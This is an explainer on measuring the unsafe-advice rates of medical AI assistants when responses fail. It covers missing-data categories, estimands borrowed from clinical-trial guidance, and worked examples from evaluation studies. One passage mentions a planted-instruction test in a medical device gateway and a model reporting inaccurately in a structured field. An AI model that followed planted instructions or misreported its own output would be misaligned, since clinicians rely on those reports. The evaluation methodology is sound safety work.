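# Estimating unsafe-output rates of clinical AI when failed responses are common

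## Failed responses and the unsafe rate

A clinical safety evaluation measures how often a medical AI assistant gives advice that could seriously harm a patient. Evaluators send the assistant a set of test questions, have clinicians or a second language model label each answer safe or unsafe, and report the unsafe share. Some answers never get a label because they are empty, break off mid-sentence, or are in a format the scoring software cannot read. If the unsafe rate differs between labelled and unlabelled answers, the reported share is wrong, and studying the labelled answers alone cannot show by how much. Statisticians call this a missing-data problem and encountered it long before language models, in surveys that people did not return and drug trials that patients left early.

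### From request to rate

Each prompt that evaluators send to the assistant counts as one *request*, and the assistant returns a response. If the evaluators asked for a fixed format, a *parser*, a program that extracts an answer or a label from text, may be able to score the response directly. Free-text advice needs a *judge*, either a clinician or a language model, who uses a written definition of serious harm to label the response safe or unsafe. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call human review the gold standard but note that it scales badly, so evaluators often use a language model as judge and have humans check a sample. The model's verdict is also text, so a parser has to extract the label from it. Finally, evaluators divide the number of unsafe responses by some total to get the unsafe rate.

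In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for medication. Eight models produced 12,000 responses. GPT-4o judged each one safe, "leaky" (some relevant drug information, no actionable guidance) or unsafe, and its labels agreed with those of two physicians on 94.3% of a 1,200-response sample. On the opening turn, 1,054 of 4,000 responses (26.4%) were unsafe. That percentage depends on how Jamil and Schmitt handled long responses and failed requests. They capped most responses at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), kept the responses that hit the cap, and retried a request only after a predefined technical fault.

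*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) defines its unsafe response rate as the proportion of queries that elicit unsafe medical content. This definition is clear enough as long as every query receives a label.

### How a response fails

A *failed response* is one that yields no safety label. Failure can happen at any step from sending the request to labeling the response. Before the assistant writes anything, the company serving the model may reject the request, or the connection may time out. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), 24 of 900 requests failed because a hosting platform was limiting traffic.

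A request can also go through but return no answer. Reasoning models deliberate at length before writing the visible answer, which can use up the whole output budget. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study outside medicine, one such model (glm-5.1) gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, and its other responses were empty or cut off.

Cut-off responses are probably the most common serious problem, because evaluators must set a length limit and the right limit varies by task. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tests models on dialogues built from health records. On one of its tasks, a 120-token limit cut off 86–88% of responses in the worst configuration, while four other tasks had almost no cut-off responses. A higher limit does not always help. In *CaseScope* (2026), a pathology benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B used all 4,096 tokens without reaching an answer in 34.7% of its responses.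 Evaluations may also record truncation as another kind of failure. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the parser found no answer in 9.8% of responses at a 1,024-token limit, and nearly all of those responses had reached the limit.

A complete response can also fail because its structure is broken or its answer fits none of the permitted labels. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) allowed four labels, from self-care to emergency referral, and at most 2.7% of any model's 300 outputs fell outside them. *AMEL* (2026) had a higher failure rate, with 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.09%) that could not be reduced to yes or no. The two models with the highest failure rates tended to begin with "This depends on ...", which is often an appropriate answer in a clinic.

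Finally, the assistant's response may be good but the judge's verdict unreadable. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), 30–50% of the verdicts on one drug-information system were unreadable. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) count each judge's missing and off-scale scores before using any of them.

A refusal such as "I can't recommend a dose; please go to an emergency department" is not a failed response, because a judge can read and label it. If unsafe means harmful advice, the label is safe. Jamil and Schmitt treated refusals this way, and *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* adds a separate measure of whether a refusal does enough to prevent unsafe assistance. An empty response gives a judge nothing to label. A safety filter may have blocked the answer, a server may have crashed, or the model may have used up its budget on reasoning, and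 the empty response doesn't show which. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counted three empty responses as safe refusals. That choice hardly matters with three cases, but it would with a hundred.

### From almost none to almost all

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, gives an unusually full account of what went missing. He put 142 questions about Australian clinical rules to 28 models, each question once on its own and once with the governing rule attached, which makes 7,952 requests. The benchmark tests knowledge of rules and does not rate harm, but its bookkeeping carries over. Thirty-eight requests have no usable score:

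| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The benchmark had attached an outdated clause to one question | 28 |
| Unparseable reply from Claude Fable 5 | 4 |
| Unparseable reply from Claude Sonnet 5.5 (two answer objects, the second correcting the first) | 2 |
| Provider timeout | 3 |
| Provider rate limit | 1 |

So Epstein's own error accounts for most of the loss, and the models and their providers account for ten requests, about 0.13%. He counted explicit declines as readable and reported them separately. This matters for a model like Claude Haiku 5.5, which declined 20.4% of the questions it was given without the rule.

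The low failure rate has two causes that may not hold elsewhere. For 25 of the 28 models, the interface enforced a fixed answer format. Epstein also left two models out of the published results. The provider of Gemma 4 31B rejected all 284 calls, and Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284. He had a sound reason to exclude the Qwen model, because any score would have rested on "a biased subset of items". Including both models would raise the share of requests without a score from 0.5% to about 4.6%, so a low published failure rate can partly reflect which models the evaluators chose to include.

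In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) show how much the rate can vary. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 non-clinical tasks with a 2,048-token limit. They asked for a closing line that began "Final answer:" and searched for it with a regular expression, a fixed text pattern. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of responses in which the parser found no answer.

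| Model | ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | SQuAD-v2 (questions on a passage) | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6 | 83.0 | 38.6 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
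| SmolLM-2 135M | 98.4 | 97.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 | 68.2 |

Whether a response fails depends on the combination of model and task. Llama-3 70B never failed on ARC-Challenge but failed on nearly every MATH problem, while a much smaller model from the same family failed far less often on MATH. EuroLLM 1.7B showed the opposite pattern. It had trouble with multiple-choice questions but little with arithmetic. The table shows that such patterns can occur, but it covers older models whose outputs were read by a rigid parser, so it doesn't predict how often a current medical assistant would fail.

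The same study also shows why failed responses shouldn't be read as incompetence. On MATH, 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses failed, and the parser's failures alone lowered its measured accuracy by 71.5 percentage points, judged against reference labels from another language model. More than three quarters of the failed responses must therefore have contained a correct answer.

### One equation, one unseen term

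Suppose evaluators send N requests and F of them fail. Among the readable responses, U₁ are unsafe. Among the failed ones, U₀ are unsafe, though nobody has counted them. Four quantities follow:

- the failure rate, f = F / N
- the readable-only rate, θ₁ = U₁ / (N − F), the share of readable responses that are unsafe
- the hidden rate, θ₀ = U₀ / F, the share of failed responses that are unsafe
- the unsafe rate, p = (U₁ + U₀) / N, the share of all requests that end in an unsafe response

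Since U₁ = (N − F)θ₁ and U₀ = Fθ₀, dividing their sum by N gives

p = (1 − f)θ₁ + fθ₀

The overall unsafe rate is the average of the unsafe rates among failed responses (θ₀) and scored responses (θ₁), weighted by the failure rate f. Evaluators can estimate f and θ₁, but the scored data don't include θ₀. The estimates of f and θ₁ have sampling error, and the judge's mistakes also affect θ₁, though standard methods exist for handling these errors.

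A hypothetical assistant, system A, receives 1,000 requests. Here, an "unsafe" response is one whose text contains harmful advice. Harm caused by not responding is a separate question.

| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| Readable, safe | 665 |
| Readable, unsafe | 35 |
| Failed: empty | 100 |
| Failed: cut off at the token limit | 120 |
| Failed: complete but malformed | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The readable-only rate is 35 / 700, or 5%. The failure rate is 30%, which is high but below that of Qwen3.5-9B in *CaseScope*. Putting both into the equation gives

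p = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × θ₀ = 0.035 + 0.3θ₀

The overall unsafe rate is 5% if 5% of the failed responses are unsafe, and 9.5% if 20% of them are. The 700 labels are equally consistent with both cases. Sending 100,000 requests instead of 1,000 would make the estimates of f and θ₁ more precise but would provide no more information about θ₀.

### Why responses go missing

Whether θ₀ resembles θ₁ depends on why responses fail. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing, and statisticians now sort missing data into three kinds on that basis. Here, X is everything the evaluators recorded about a request, and Y is whether the response is unsafe.

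Responses are *missing completely at random* when failure is unrelated to both X and Y: P(fail | X, Y) = P(fail). The failed responses are then a random sample of all responses, and θ₀ and θ₁ differ only by chance. The 24 lost requests in the *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* come close to meeting this condition. They failed in periods of heavy traffic and were spread across types of question. But all 24 were sent to Llama-3.3-70B, so the loss looks random within that model but not across the study.

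Responses are *missing at random* when, given what the evaluators recorded, failure does not depend on harm: P(fail | X, Y) = P(fail | X). For example, a patient with kidney disease and nine prescriptions might ask about a new painkiller. The question calls for a long answer, which is more likely to hit the token limit, and the assistant is also more likely to say something dangerous. Across the whole evaluation, failed responses are therefore more dangerous than readable ones. But if the evaluators recorded how complex each case was, and cut-off answers are no more dangerous than complete ones among equally complex cases, then complexity explains the whole difference and the responses are missing at random.

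Responses are *missing not at random* when failure is still related to harm after the evaluators account for X. Among equally complex cases, the assistant's longest answers may be those that give a drug regimen dose by dose, and these may be both the most dangerous and the most likely to be cut off. A provider's filter may also blank a response because of its content. Safer answers can also fail more often, if an assistant that adds warnings and referrals runs out of room more often than one that only gives a dose.

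There is some evidence that cut-off responses differ from complete ones. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), which tested school arithmetic with a 512-token limit, 99.0% of finished responses were correct, compared with 31.8% of cut-off ones. Part of that gap exists because a response that stops early may never state its answer, and part is presumably because harder problems need longer responses. These figures concern arithmetic, not harm, but they make it hard to assume without further argument that responses are cut off at random.

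Published evaluations sometimes misclassify failed responses. The simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treat empty responses from safety refusals as missing completely at random, like those from network delays. This is highly implausible in a safety evaluation, because safety mechanisms react to content. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) makes the opposite error. It had no score for 158 of 3,000 cells, and it infers that they are not missing at random partly because the losses fall on three of eight models. But evaluators know which model produced each response, and failures that depend only on recorded information are missing at random by definition. The study has better evidence from one instrument, where the answers themselves caused the loss because Claude answered exactly zero to every scored item,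 leaving no profile to analyse.

System A's 300 failures may have different causes. An outage could explain the 100 empty responses, case complexity the 120 cut-offs, and a recurring formatting error the 80 malformed ones. Evaluators can partly test such explanations by comparing failure rates across the variables they recorded. In *AMEL*, the unparseable share ranged from 6.3% to 9.7% across experimental conditions, which is unlikely if responses failed completely at random. But these comparisons cannot distinguish missing at random from missing not at random. That depends on whether failed responses are more harmful than readable ones to otherwise similar requests, which evaluators cannot determine because the failed responses have no labels.

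## What a failed response counts as

Rubin's three kinds of missing data all require a failed response to have a true label, Y, that the evaluators did not record. Some failed responses do have one, but when the assistant produced no text, there was never a label to record. Evaluators then have to decide what to count before any statistical method can help.

### Unread text and absent text

System A's 80 malformed responses are complete answers that have no label because the parser stopped at a missing bracket. A clinician could still read one and tell whether its advice is dangerous. The same is true of a good answer whose judge returned an unreadable verdict. In both cases, the labels are missing data in the ordinary sense, and evaluators can recover them by reading the answers.

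The evaluators already know that the 100 empty responses gave no advice, so more labelling will never reveal harmful advice in them. They may not know whether the lack of an answer could have hurt anyone.

In each of the 120 cut-off responses, a judge can label the text up to the token limit, but the assistant never delivered the rest.

A record can be empty even when the assistant wrote a reply. The evaluators' script may have saved the wrong field, or the connection may have dropped after the assistant finished writing. In those cases the text existed and only its label is missing. Suppose, though, that system A's 100 empty responses were empty both in the log and on the user's screen.

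Drug trials have a similar problem when a patient dies before anyone can measure the outcome. Suppose a trial measures how well patients walk after six months. A patient who misses the six-month appointment has a walking ability that nobody measured, while a patient who died in the fourth month has none. The standard treatment of this distinction is E9(R1), a guideline adopted in 2019 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The American edition is FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under E9(R1), a patient's withdrawal from the study creates missing data, which statisticians deal with in the analysis. Death is an *intercurrent event*, meaning one that happens after treatment starts and affects either the interpretation or the existence of a measurement. Trialists have to decide what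 such an event means for their clinical question before they choose a method of analysis.

After more than five years of working with the ICH guideline, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, asked ICH to clarify what "existence of the measurements" means. A dead patient has no blood pressure to measure. Some people also class a mishandled laboratory sample as an intercurrent event because it too leaves no result, but others reply that the patient had a meaningful blood value and the study lost it. Fletcher and colleagues want to clearly separate events that end the outcome from failures in running the study. On that view, a parser error is a failure in running the study, like a mishandled sample, while an empty reply is closer to a death, after which there is no outcome to measure.

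A death in a clinical trial is an imperfect analogy for a failed response, because death is final and always bad. Trialists can often agree to score death as the worst possible outcome, but a failed response has no such obvious score. A user who gets a blank screen may try again and lose only a few seconds, or may have chest pain and go to bed instead of seeking care.

### Four estimands

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that evaluators want to estimate. For a medical assistant, they could reasonably choose any of four estimands. System A gave 200 failed responses that contain text (120 cut off, 80 malformed) and 100 empty ones. Let u be the number of the 200 that are harmful, and let s be the number of the 100 where getting no answer could seriously harm the patient. Assume users see whatever text the assistant produced.

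| Estimand | Formula for system A | What the data permit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm among readable responses (θ₁) | 35 / 700 | 5% |
| Harmful advice per request (p) | (35 + u) / 1,000 | 3.5% to 23.5% |
| Harm per request, including harm from silence | (35 + u + s) / 1,000 | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| Unsafe or failed | (35 + 300) / 1,000 | 33.5% |

The readable-only rate is the share of readable responses that are harmful. It ignores failed responses, so it needs no assumptions about them. A hospital whose software shows clinicians only the responses it can parse might want this rate, provided its parser rejects the same responses as the evaluators' parser. For most other purposes, the rate describes a group of responses that nobody deliberately chose and that changes whenever someone edits the parser.

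The unsafe rate p is the share of requests that receive harmful advice. Sorting the failures by type narrows the range for p. The 100 empty responses contain no advice, so at most 200 of the 300 failures can be harmful, and the hidden rate θ₀ cannot exceed 67%. Without that information, the upper limit for p would be 33.5%. The weakness of this estimand is that an assistant that returned a blank screen to every patient would score 0%.

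Counting the harm caused by a missing response fixes that problem, but evaluators would also have to count harm from legible answers that omit what the patient needed. "I can't help with that" leaves someone with chest pain in much the same position as no reply, so it would be odd to count only one of them. The judges looked only for harmful advice when they labelled 665 of system A's responses safe, so they would have to review those responses again. The 33.5% ceiling in the table holds only if they find no harmful omissions.

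"Unsafe or failed" is a single composite outcome. It can be calculated exactly from the data because every failure counts, whatever it contained. Its value equals the ceiling of the row above, but the composite is the measured share of requests that did not produce a readable, safe answer, while the ceiling is the highest harm rate consistent with the data. Reporting the composite as a harm rate treats a missing bracket as equivalent to an overdose, so it helps to print its two parts, 3.5% unsafe and 30% failed, beside the total.

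### How trial statisticians handle the same choice

The FDA lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Four of them help show what the estimands above assume, though the fit is poor in places.

A *composite variable* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. In a trial that scores treatment as a success or a failure, a patient who stops because of toxicity counts as a failure. Progression-free survival, a common measure in cancer trials, counts both tumour growth and death. "Unsafe or failed" is also a composite. "Harm including silence" is a selective composite, because it counts a silence only where it could do harm. Researchers who measure physical functioning sometimes give patients who die a value that reflects the inability to function. This works because all patients who die share that inability, whereas silences can have very different consequences.

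Under a *treatment policy* strategy, investigators use the outcome as it occurred, whether or not the event happened. If a patient took an extra drug, they still use that patient's final measurement. For a malformed or cut-off reply, this means judging the text as the user received it, even though it is broken. The strategy cannot handle an empty reply because there is no text to judge, just as FDA says it cannot handle death because there is no later value to use.

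A *while-on-treatment* strategy counts what happened up to the event. For example, a trial in terminal illness might measure whether a drug relieved symptoms while the patients were alive. Under this strategy, an empty reply counts as zero because it gave no harmful advice before it ended. Harmful advice per request therefore combines two strategies, treatment policy for broken text and while-on-treatment for empty replies. E9(R1) allows this because different events can call for different strategies.

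Survival analysts face the same choice when one event prevents another. In *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE*, Noma (2026) distinguishes the rate of heart-failure hospitalisation among people who are still event-free from the probability of being hospitalised by a given date when some people die first. He calls the two related but not interchangeable. A drug that killed patients quickly could lower the probability of hospitalisation, much as an assistant that crashes often can have a low p. FDA advises trialists who use a while-on-treatment estimand to also report when the intercurrent events occurred. Evaluators can similarly report the failure rate next to p.

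A *hypothetical* strategy estimates what would have happened without the event. None of the four estimands uses it, but evaluators who drop cut-off responses may want to know something similar, namely what the assistant would have advised with more room. FDA wants trialists to specify and justify the imagined scenario. For instance, it doubts the value of estimating how patients who stopped a drug because of side effects would have fared if they had continued. A higher token limit is a sensible scenario if the product will run with one, and evaluators can test it by resending the requests. The reply that a provider's safety filter suppressed matters less to someone who will only use the assistant with the filter on.

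The rate of harm among readable responses matches none of the strategies. It resembles the *principal stratum* strategy, but that strategy concerns patients who would or would not experience the event under a given treatment, and FDA distinguishes them from patients who actually did or did not experience it. When failed responses are truly empty, the rate is more like an average over survivors, which FDA considers inappropriate as the only summary when a treatment affects survival.

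The mapping is also loose because E9(R1) deals mainly with differences between treatments in patients followed over time, whereas an unsafe rate describes one system, and a request is usually over in seconds. An empty reply is also the assistant's output itself, unlike a death, which happens to a patient after treatment begins. Evaluators therefore can't use E9(R1) to determine which estimand is correct, but they can use its discipline of writing down what every type of failure will count as.

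### How harmful is silence?

To estimate harm including silence, evaluators need a value for s, and one medical benchmark, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), has a figure that looks suitable. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and come from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care asked specialists for advice. Each case also has ten variants that should not change the advice, for 1,100 tasks in all. Three physicians used a nine-point scale to rate 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. A language model matches each assistant's free-text plan to the list of actions.

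In the 2026 revision of the NOHARM benchmark, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical "Do Nothing" adviser that makes no recommendations. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. If a model with a severe-error rate of 24.6% stopped making recommendations, it would therefore do worse on NOHARM, on average, but its rate would fall to zero under a definition that counts only harmful advice.

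An empty reply contains no recommendation, so 37% is the natural first guess for its harm rate. Applying that rate to system A's 100 empty responses gives s = 37 and narrows the range for harm including silence to 7.2–27.2%. But the calculation rests on some doubtful assumptions.

"Do Nothing" means that none of the necessary actions take place. A doctor who receives an empty response will probably try again, look the question up or phone a colleague, which would make the 37% rate of severe harm too high. But the cases come from outpatient consultations, which Wu and colleagues describe as generally low in acuity. Among people asking about chest pain or an overdose, an empty response could be severely harmful far more than 37% of the time. Empty responses are also unlikely to be a random sample of requests. If long, complicated cases use up the assistant's output budget, empty responses will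 be concentrated in the cases that require the greatest number of important actions.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as real-world event rates, because the figures depend on the chosen cases and the scoring lists. The 37% is good evidence that the harm of silence is not zero, but it is only a placeholder for s in another evaluation. Physicians could replace it without seeing the missing replies, by reviewing the unanswered requests and judging what would happen if the patient got no help.

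### Cases that test the definitions

The table below applies the four estimands to some awkward requests. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, and one misplaced character can stop a program from reading it. Methotrexate is a drug that arthritis patients take once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can be fatal.

| What happens | Readable only | Harmful advice per request | Including silence | Unsafe or failed |
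|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reply to a person with crushing chest pain | Left out | No | Yes, if delay could do serious harm | Yes |
| Daily methotrexate for arthritis in broken JSON; user sees the raw text | Left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same reply; user sees only an error message | Left out | No | Depends on the need for an answer | Yes |
| Reply cut off before an essential warning | Left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
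| Empty first reply, safe reply after an automatic retry | Safe | No | No, if the delay was trivial | No |
| Failure that hands the user to a clinician | Left out | No | Depends on the wait | Yes, unless a handover counts as an answer |

The methotrexate reply appears twice because its label depends on the software around the assistant. A person who sees the raw text can read the dose despite the missing bracket, but an application that discards JSON it can't parse shows the user nothing. The evaluators' log is the same in both cases, so they have to know which product they are testing to label the reply.

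A complete and readable response can pose the same problem. Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, built software that lets language models read data from simulated patient monitors and ventilators but not operate them. They ran five models on 28 tasks, three times each, and 414 of the 420 responses passed. Three of the six failures were GPT-OSS 20B's three attempts at one task, in which it correctly stated in prose that no alarm was active but set a machine-readable field called "active_alarm" to true. In the other three, GPT-4.1 mini handled a planted instruction properly but set a field declaring that it had followed the instruction.

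A nurse who reads the GPT-OSS sentence gets the correct information, but a program that reads the field raises a false alarm. If the prose had reported an alarm and the field had said "false", the nurse would have known about the alarm and the program would have missed it. Gerlach and Fischer graded the field and counted all six responses as failures, but they caution that a failed task is not the same as a demonstrated unsafe action. Results from two models on two synthetic tasks can't establish how common such contradictions are, but they do show that evaluators must specify whether a person or software will read the output before a judge can label it unsafe. If both will use the output, evaluators can label the prose and the fields separately and count a request as unsafe when either could cause serious harm.

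For the cut-off reply, suppose the assistant writes "take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day" and reaches the token limit just before "but not with your kidney disease". The delivered text is dangerous, although the full answer would have been safe. The unsafe label is correct if the product has the same limit as the test. If the product's limit is higher, the label reflects the test's lower limit and may not apply to the product. Truncation can also lead to a safe label by removing a dangerous dose from the end of an answer. A judge who reads cut-off text can therefore tell what the user received, but not what the assistant would have written next.

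The retry row depends on counting requests rather than attempts. If the product automatically tries again, the user deals only with the final reply, so the treatment policy approach judges that reply. If the evaluators retry but the product does not, they are measuring a more reliable assistant than the one patients will use. Handover to a clinician works like rescue medication in a trial. It may protect the patient very well, but that protection reflects the whole service and is little evidence of how safe the assistant would be where no clinician is on call.

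### Deliberate abstention

Some assistants decline to answer because they judge that they know too little. These abstentions can look like failures in a summary table, and the choice of denominator matters for them in the same way. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) created 200 test states by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. In one version of the test, Qwen 3.8 27B could either diagnose or abstain. In another, it could diagnose, defer to a clinician, or ask for one more piece of evidence and then diagnose or defer.

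| Qwen's final outcomes | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when no evidence was left to reveal | – | 25 |
| Wrong, as a share of diagnoses | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| Wrong, as a share of all 200 states | 16.0% | 15.0% |

The ranking of the two versions depends on the denominator. With the extra options, Qwen was wrong slightly less often per patient state but more often per diagnosis. The difference per state is one percentage point, well within chance, so neither version is clearly safer, but a reader who saw only one row could conclude otherwise. Yang and Wu define both measures, as well as the share of states in which the model makes a diagnosis.

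Their runs had no parsing failures, so every gap in the first column was an abstention. If 63 responses had come back empty instead, the percentages would have been the same, but the effect on users would have been quite different, because an abstention tells the user to look for help elsewhere and an empty response does not. Abstentions, like other refusals, count as readable, so any that system A made are already among its 700 labelled responses.

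The 25 requests for evidence that did not exist are harder to classify. Qwen had already seen everything about the patient and still asked for more. Yang and Wu counted these responses as a separate outcome rather than as deferrals. The responses are legible and contain no harmful advice, so they count as safe under the first two estimands and are not failures under the composite. Only the estimand that includes harm from silence can account for these patients getting neither a diagnosis nor a referral. The 67 deferrals are also hard to judge, because the dataset records the correct diagnosis for every patient but not whether a clinician was needed. Yang and Wu therefore do not score deferral as a correct action.

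## Leaving failed responses out

Many evaluators delete the failed responses and calculate the unsafe rate from the rest. Statisticians call this *complete-case analysis*. For system A, it gives the readable-only rate θ₁, 5%. This figure is misleading when evaluators present it as p, the share of all requests that receive harmful advice.

### How large the error is

Since p = (1 − f)θ₁ + fθ₀, subtracting p from θ₁ gives

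θ₁ − p = θ₁ − (1 − f)θ₁ − fθ₀ = f(θ₁ − θ₀)

The error is the failure rate multiplied by the difference between the two unsafe rates. For system A, f is 0.3 and θ₁ is 5%:

| Hidden rate θ₀ | Harmful responses among the 300 failures | True unsafe rate p | Error of the reported 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.8% | +1.2 points |
| 5% | 15 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 9.5% | −4.5 points |
| 50% | 150 | 18.5% | −13.5 points |

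Leaving out failed responses can overstate system A's unsafe rate by at most 1.5 points, because the unsafe rate among failed responses cannot fall below zero, but it can understate system A's rate by more than ten points. For any mostly safe assistant, the large errors all make it look safer than it is.

A confidence interval does not account for the failed responses that were left out. The usual 95% interval for 35 out of 700 is about 3.6% to 6.9%, which does not include the true rate in the last two rows.

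Deleting failed responses shifts the estimate by at most f, so it does little damage when f is small compared with the unsafe rate. If 2% of responses fail, and 0.5% of the readable ones and half of the failed ones are unsafe, then p is 1.49%, about three times the reported 0.5%. Deletion is also harmless, at any failure rate, when failed responses are unsafe as often as the rest. That would be true, apart from chance differences, if a logging fault erased the judge's verdict on a random 30% of responses.

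### Exclusion in medical evaluations

The triage study *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* excluded outputs that matched none of its four labels from both its accuracy scores and its safety measures. No model lost more than eight of the 300 inquiries this way. But only 26 of the inquiries were emergencies, the cases that matter most, and a model that failed on eight of those would have lost almost a third of them.

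The published figures suggest that this did not happen to the leading models. Llama3.1-8B had three failed responses and correctly identified 42.3% of the emergencies, or 11 out of 26. No smaller denominator gives that percentage, so all 26 emergencies apparently stayed in the calculation. The same arithmetic works for Qwen3-8B, which had two failed responses. If evaluators reported the number of failures in each category, readers would not have to work this out. In the study's separate simulation of a clinic's workflow, invalid outputs went to a human reviewer, which is closer to what a careful clinic would do.

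*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) excluded more data. In this benchmark, ten models judged the reliability of clinical trials under the risk-of-bias rules of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The rules form a decision tree that turns 22 detailed answers into an overall rating. The software retried malformed outputs and excluded any it still could not parse, so it scored between 554 and 626 of the 626 assessments for each model.

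Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the best score and the most failures. It followed the rules from start to finish in 250 of its 554 parsed assessments (45.1%), and another 72 assessments are missing. If every model's missing assessments counted as inconsistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would be 39.9%, and its lead over Gemini 3 Flash would shrink from 6.7 points to 1.6. Huang and colleagues excluded failed responses to show that low scores came from poor reasoning, not poor formatting. They succeeded for Llama 3.3 70B, since all 626 of its assessments parsed and none was consistent throughout.

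### Filling the gaps at random

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, also excluded failed responses, but then checked whether this had changed their results. They gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, with a medical error in one note of each pair. The models read each note separately. A pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the note with the error and cleared the other. They dropped any pair in which either verdict was unreadable.

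They tested each of the 15 models on four datasets with four combinations of prompt and sampling method, for a total of 240 runs. The failure rate exceeded 5% in nine runs and reached 24.5% in the worst. For the check, they filled in the unreadable verdicts at random, using the model's own overall accuracy, and recalculated the scores. Every model's average changed by less than half a percentage point. The same 13 models stayed below 25%, the score that random guessing would earn on balanced pairs.

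This result offers little reassurance because the check was almost bound to produce it. The random verdicts are based on the model's overall accuracy, which comes from its readable outputs, so they make the failed outputs resemble the readable ones. Applied to system A, the method would give each of the 300 failed responses a 5% chance of being unsafe. That would add about 15 unsafe responses to the known 35, for a total of 50 out of 1,000, which is again 5%. The estimate would usually be within half a percentage point of the original figure whether 3 or 150 of the failed responses were actually harmful.

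The small changes that Zhang and Beheshti saw probably have another source. Their models got both notes of a pair right less often than their accuracy on separate notes would predict. The random verdicts were drawn independently for each note, which raises the score slightly. Six of the seven averages that changed went up. Each average also covers 16 runs, so the few runs with many failures have less effect on it. The check is useful evidence that dropping whole pairs did not distort the scores much, provided that failed outputs are as accurate as readable ones. To test that condition, Zhang and Beheshti would have had to fill the gaps with verdicts whose accuracy was well above or below the observed one.

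### What tests of missingness can detect

Evaluators can also look for patterns in which requests fail. *AMEL*, for example, tests whether a language model's yes-or-no verdicts drift after a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation. It reports a failure rate of 7.09% overall, 9.71% with no earlier verdicts, 6.29% after mostly "no", 7.38% after mostly "yes" and 6.96% after an even mixture.

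A *chi-squared test* shows whether chance could explain such differences. If the history made no difference, each condition should lose about 7.09% of its responses. For each condition, the analyst subtracts the expected number of failures from the actual number, squares the result, and divides by the expected number. The analyst then does the same for the readable responses and adds everything up. The total in *AMEL* is 96.58. With four conditions, chance alone would push it above 7.8 one time in twenty, so these responses are not missing completely at random.

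A *logistic model* of failure can examine several recorded variables at once:

log[P(fail) / (1 − P(fail))] = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Each coefficient β describes how the log odds of failure change with one variable when the others stay the same. For *AMEL*, such a model would have to include which assistant answered, because failure depended far more on the assistant than on the history. Qwen3 30B failed on 28.4% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 4 out of 8,190.

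The failures of Claude Opus 4.6 did not vary significantly with the history, and *AMEL* concludes that they are "roughly MAR", meaning missing at random. That doesn't follow, because the history is a recorded variable and the missing-at-random assumption concerns the answers that nobody could read. There is some reason to worry about those answers. Many of the unreadable responses hedge, so they may come disproportionately from questions on which the model was undecided, and the drift was about twice as strong on such questions. *AMEL* also includes a much harsher check, which gives every unreadable response the answer that most weakens the drift. The effect then keeps its direction but shrinks from −0.17 to −0.025 standard deviations.

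A more sophisticated test would not have settled the matter, as two versions of system A show. In the first version, failure has nothing to do with harm:

| | Readable | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 665 | 285 | 30% |
| Unsafe | 35 | 15 | 30% |

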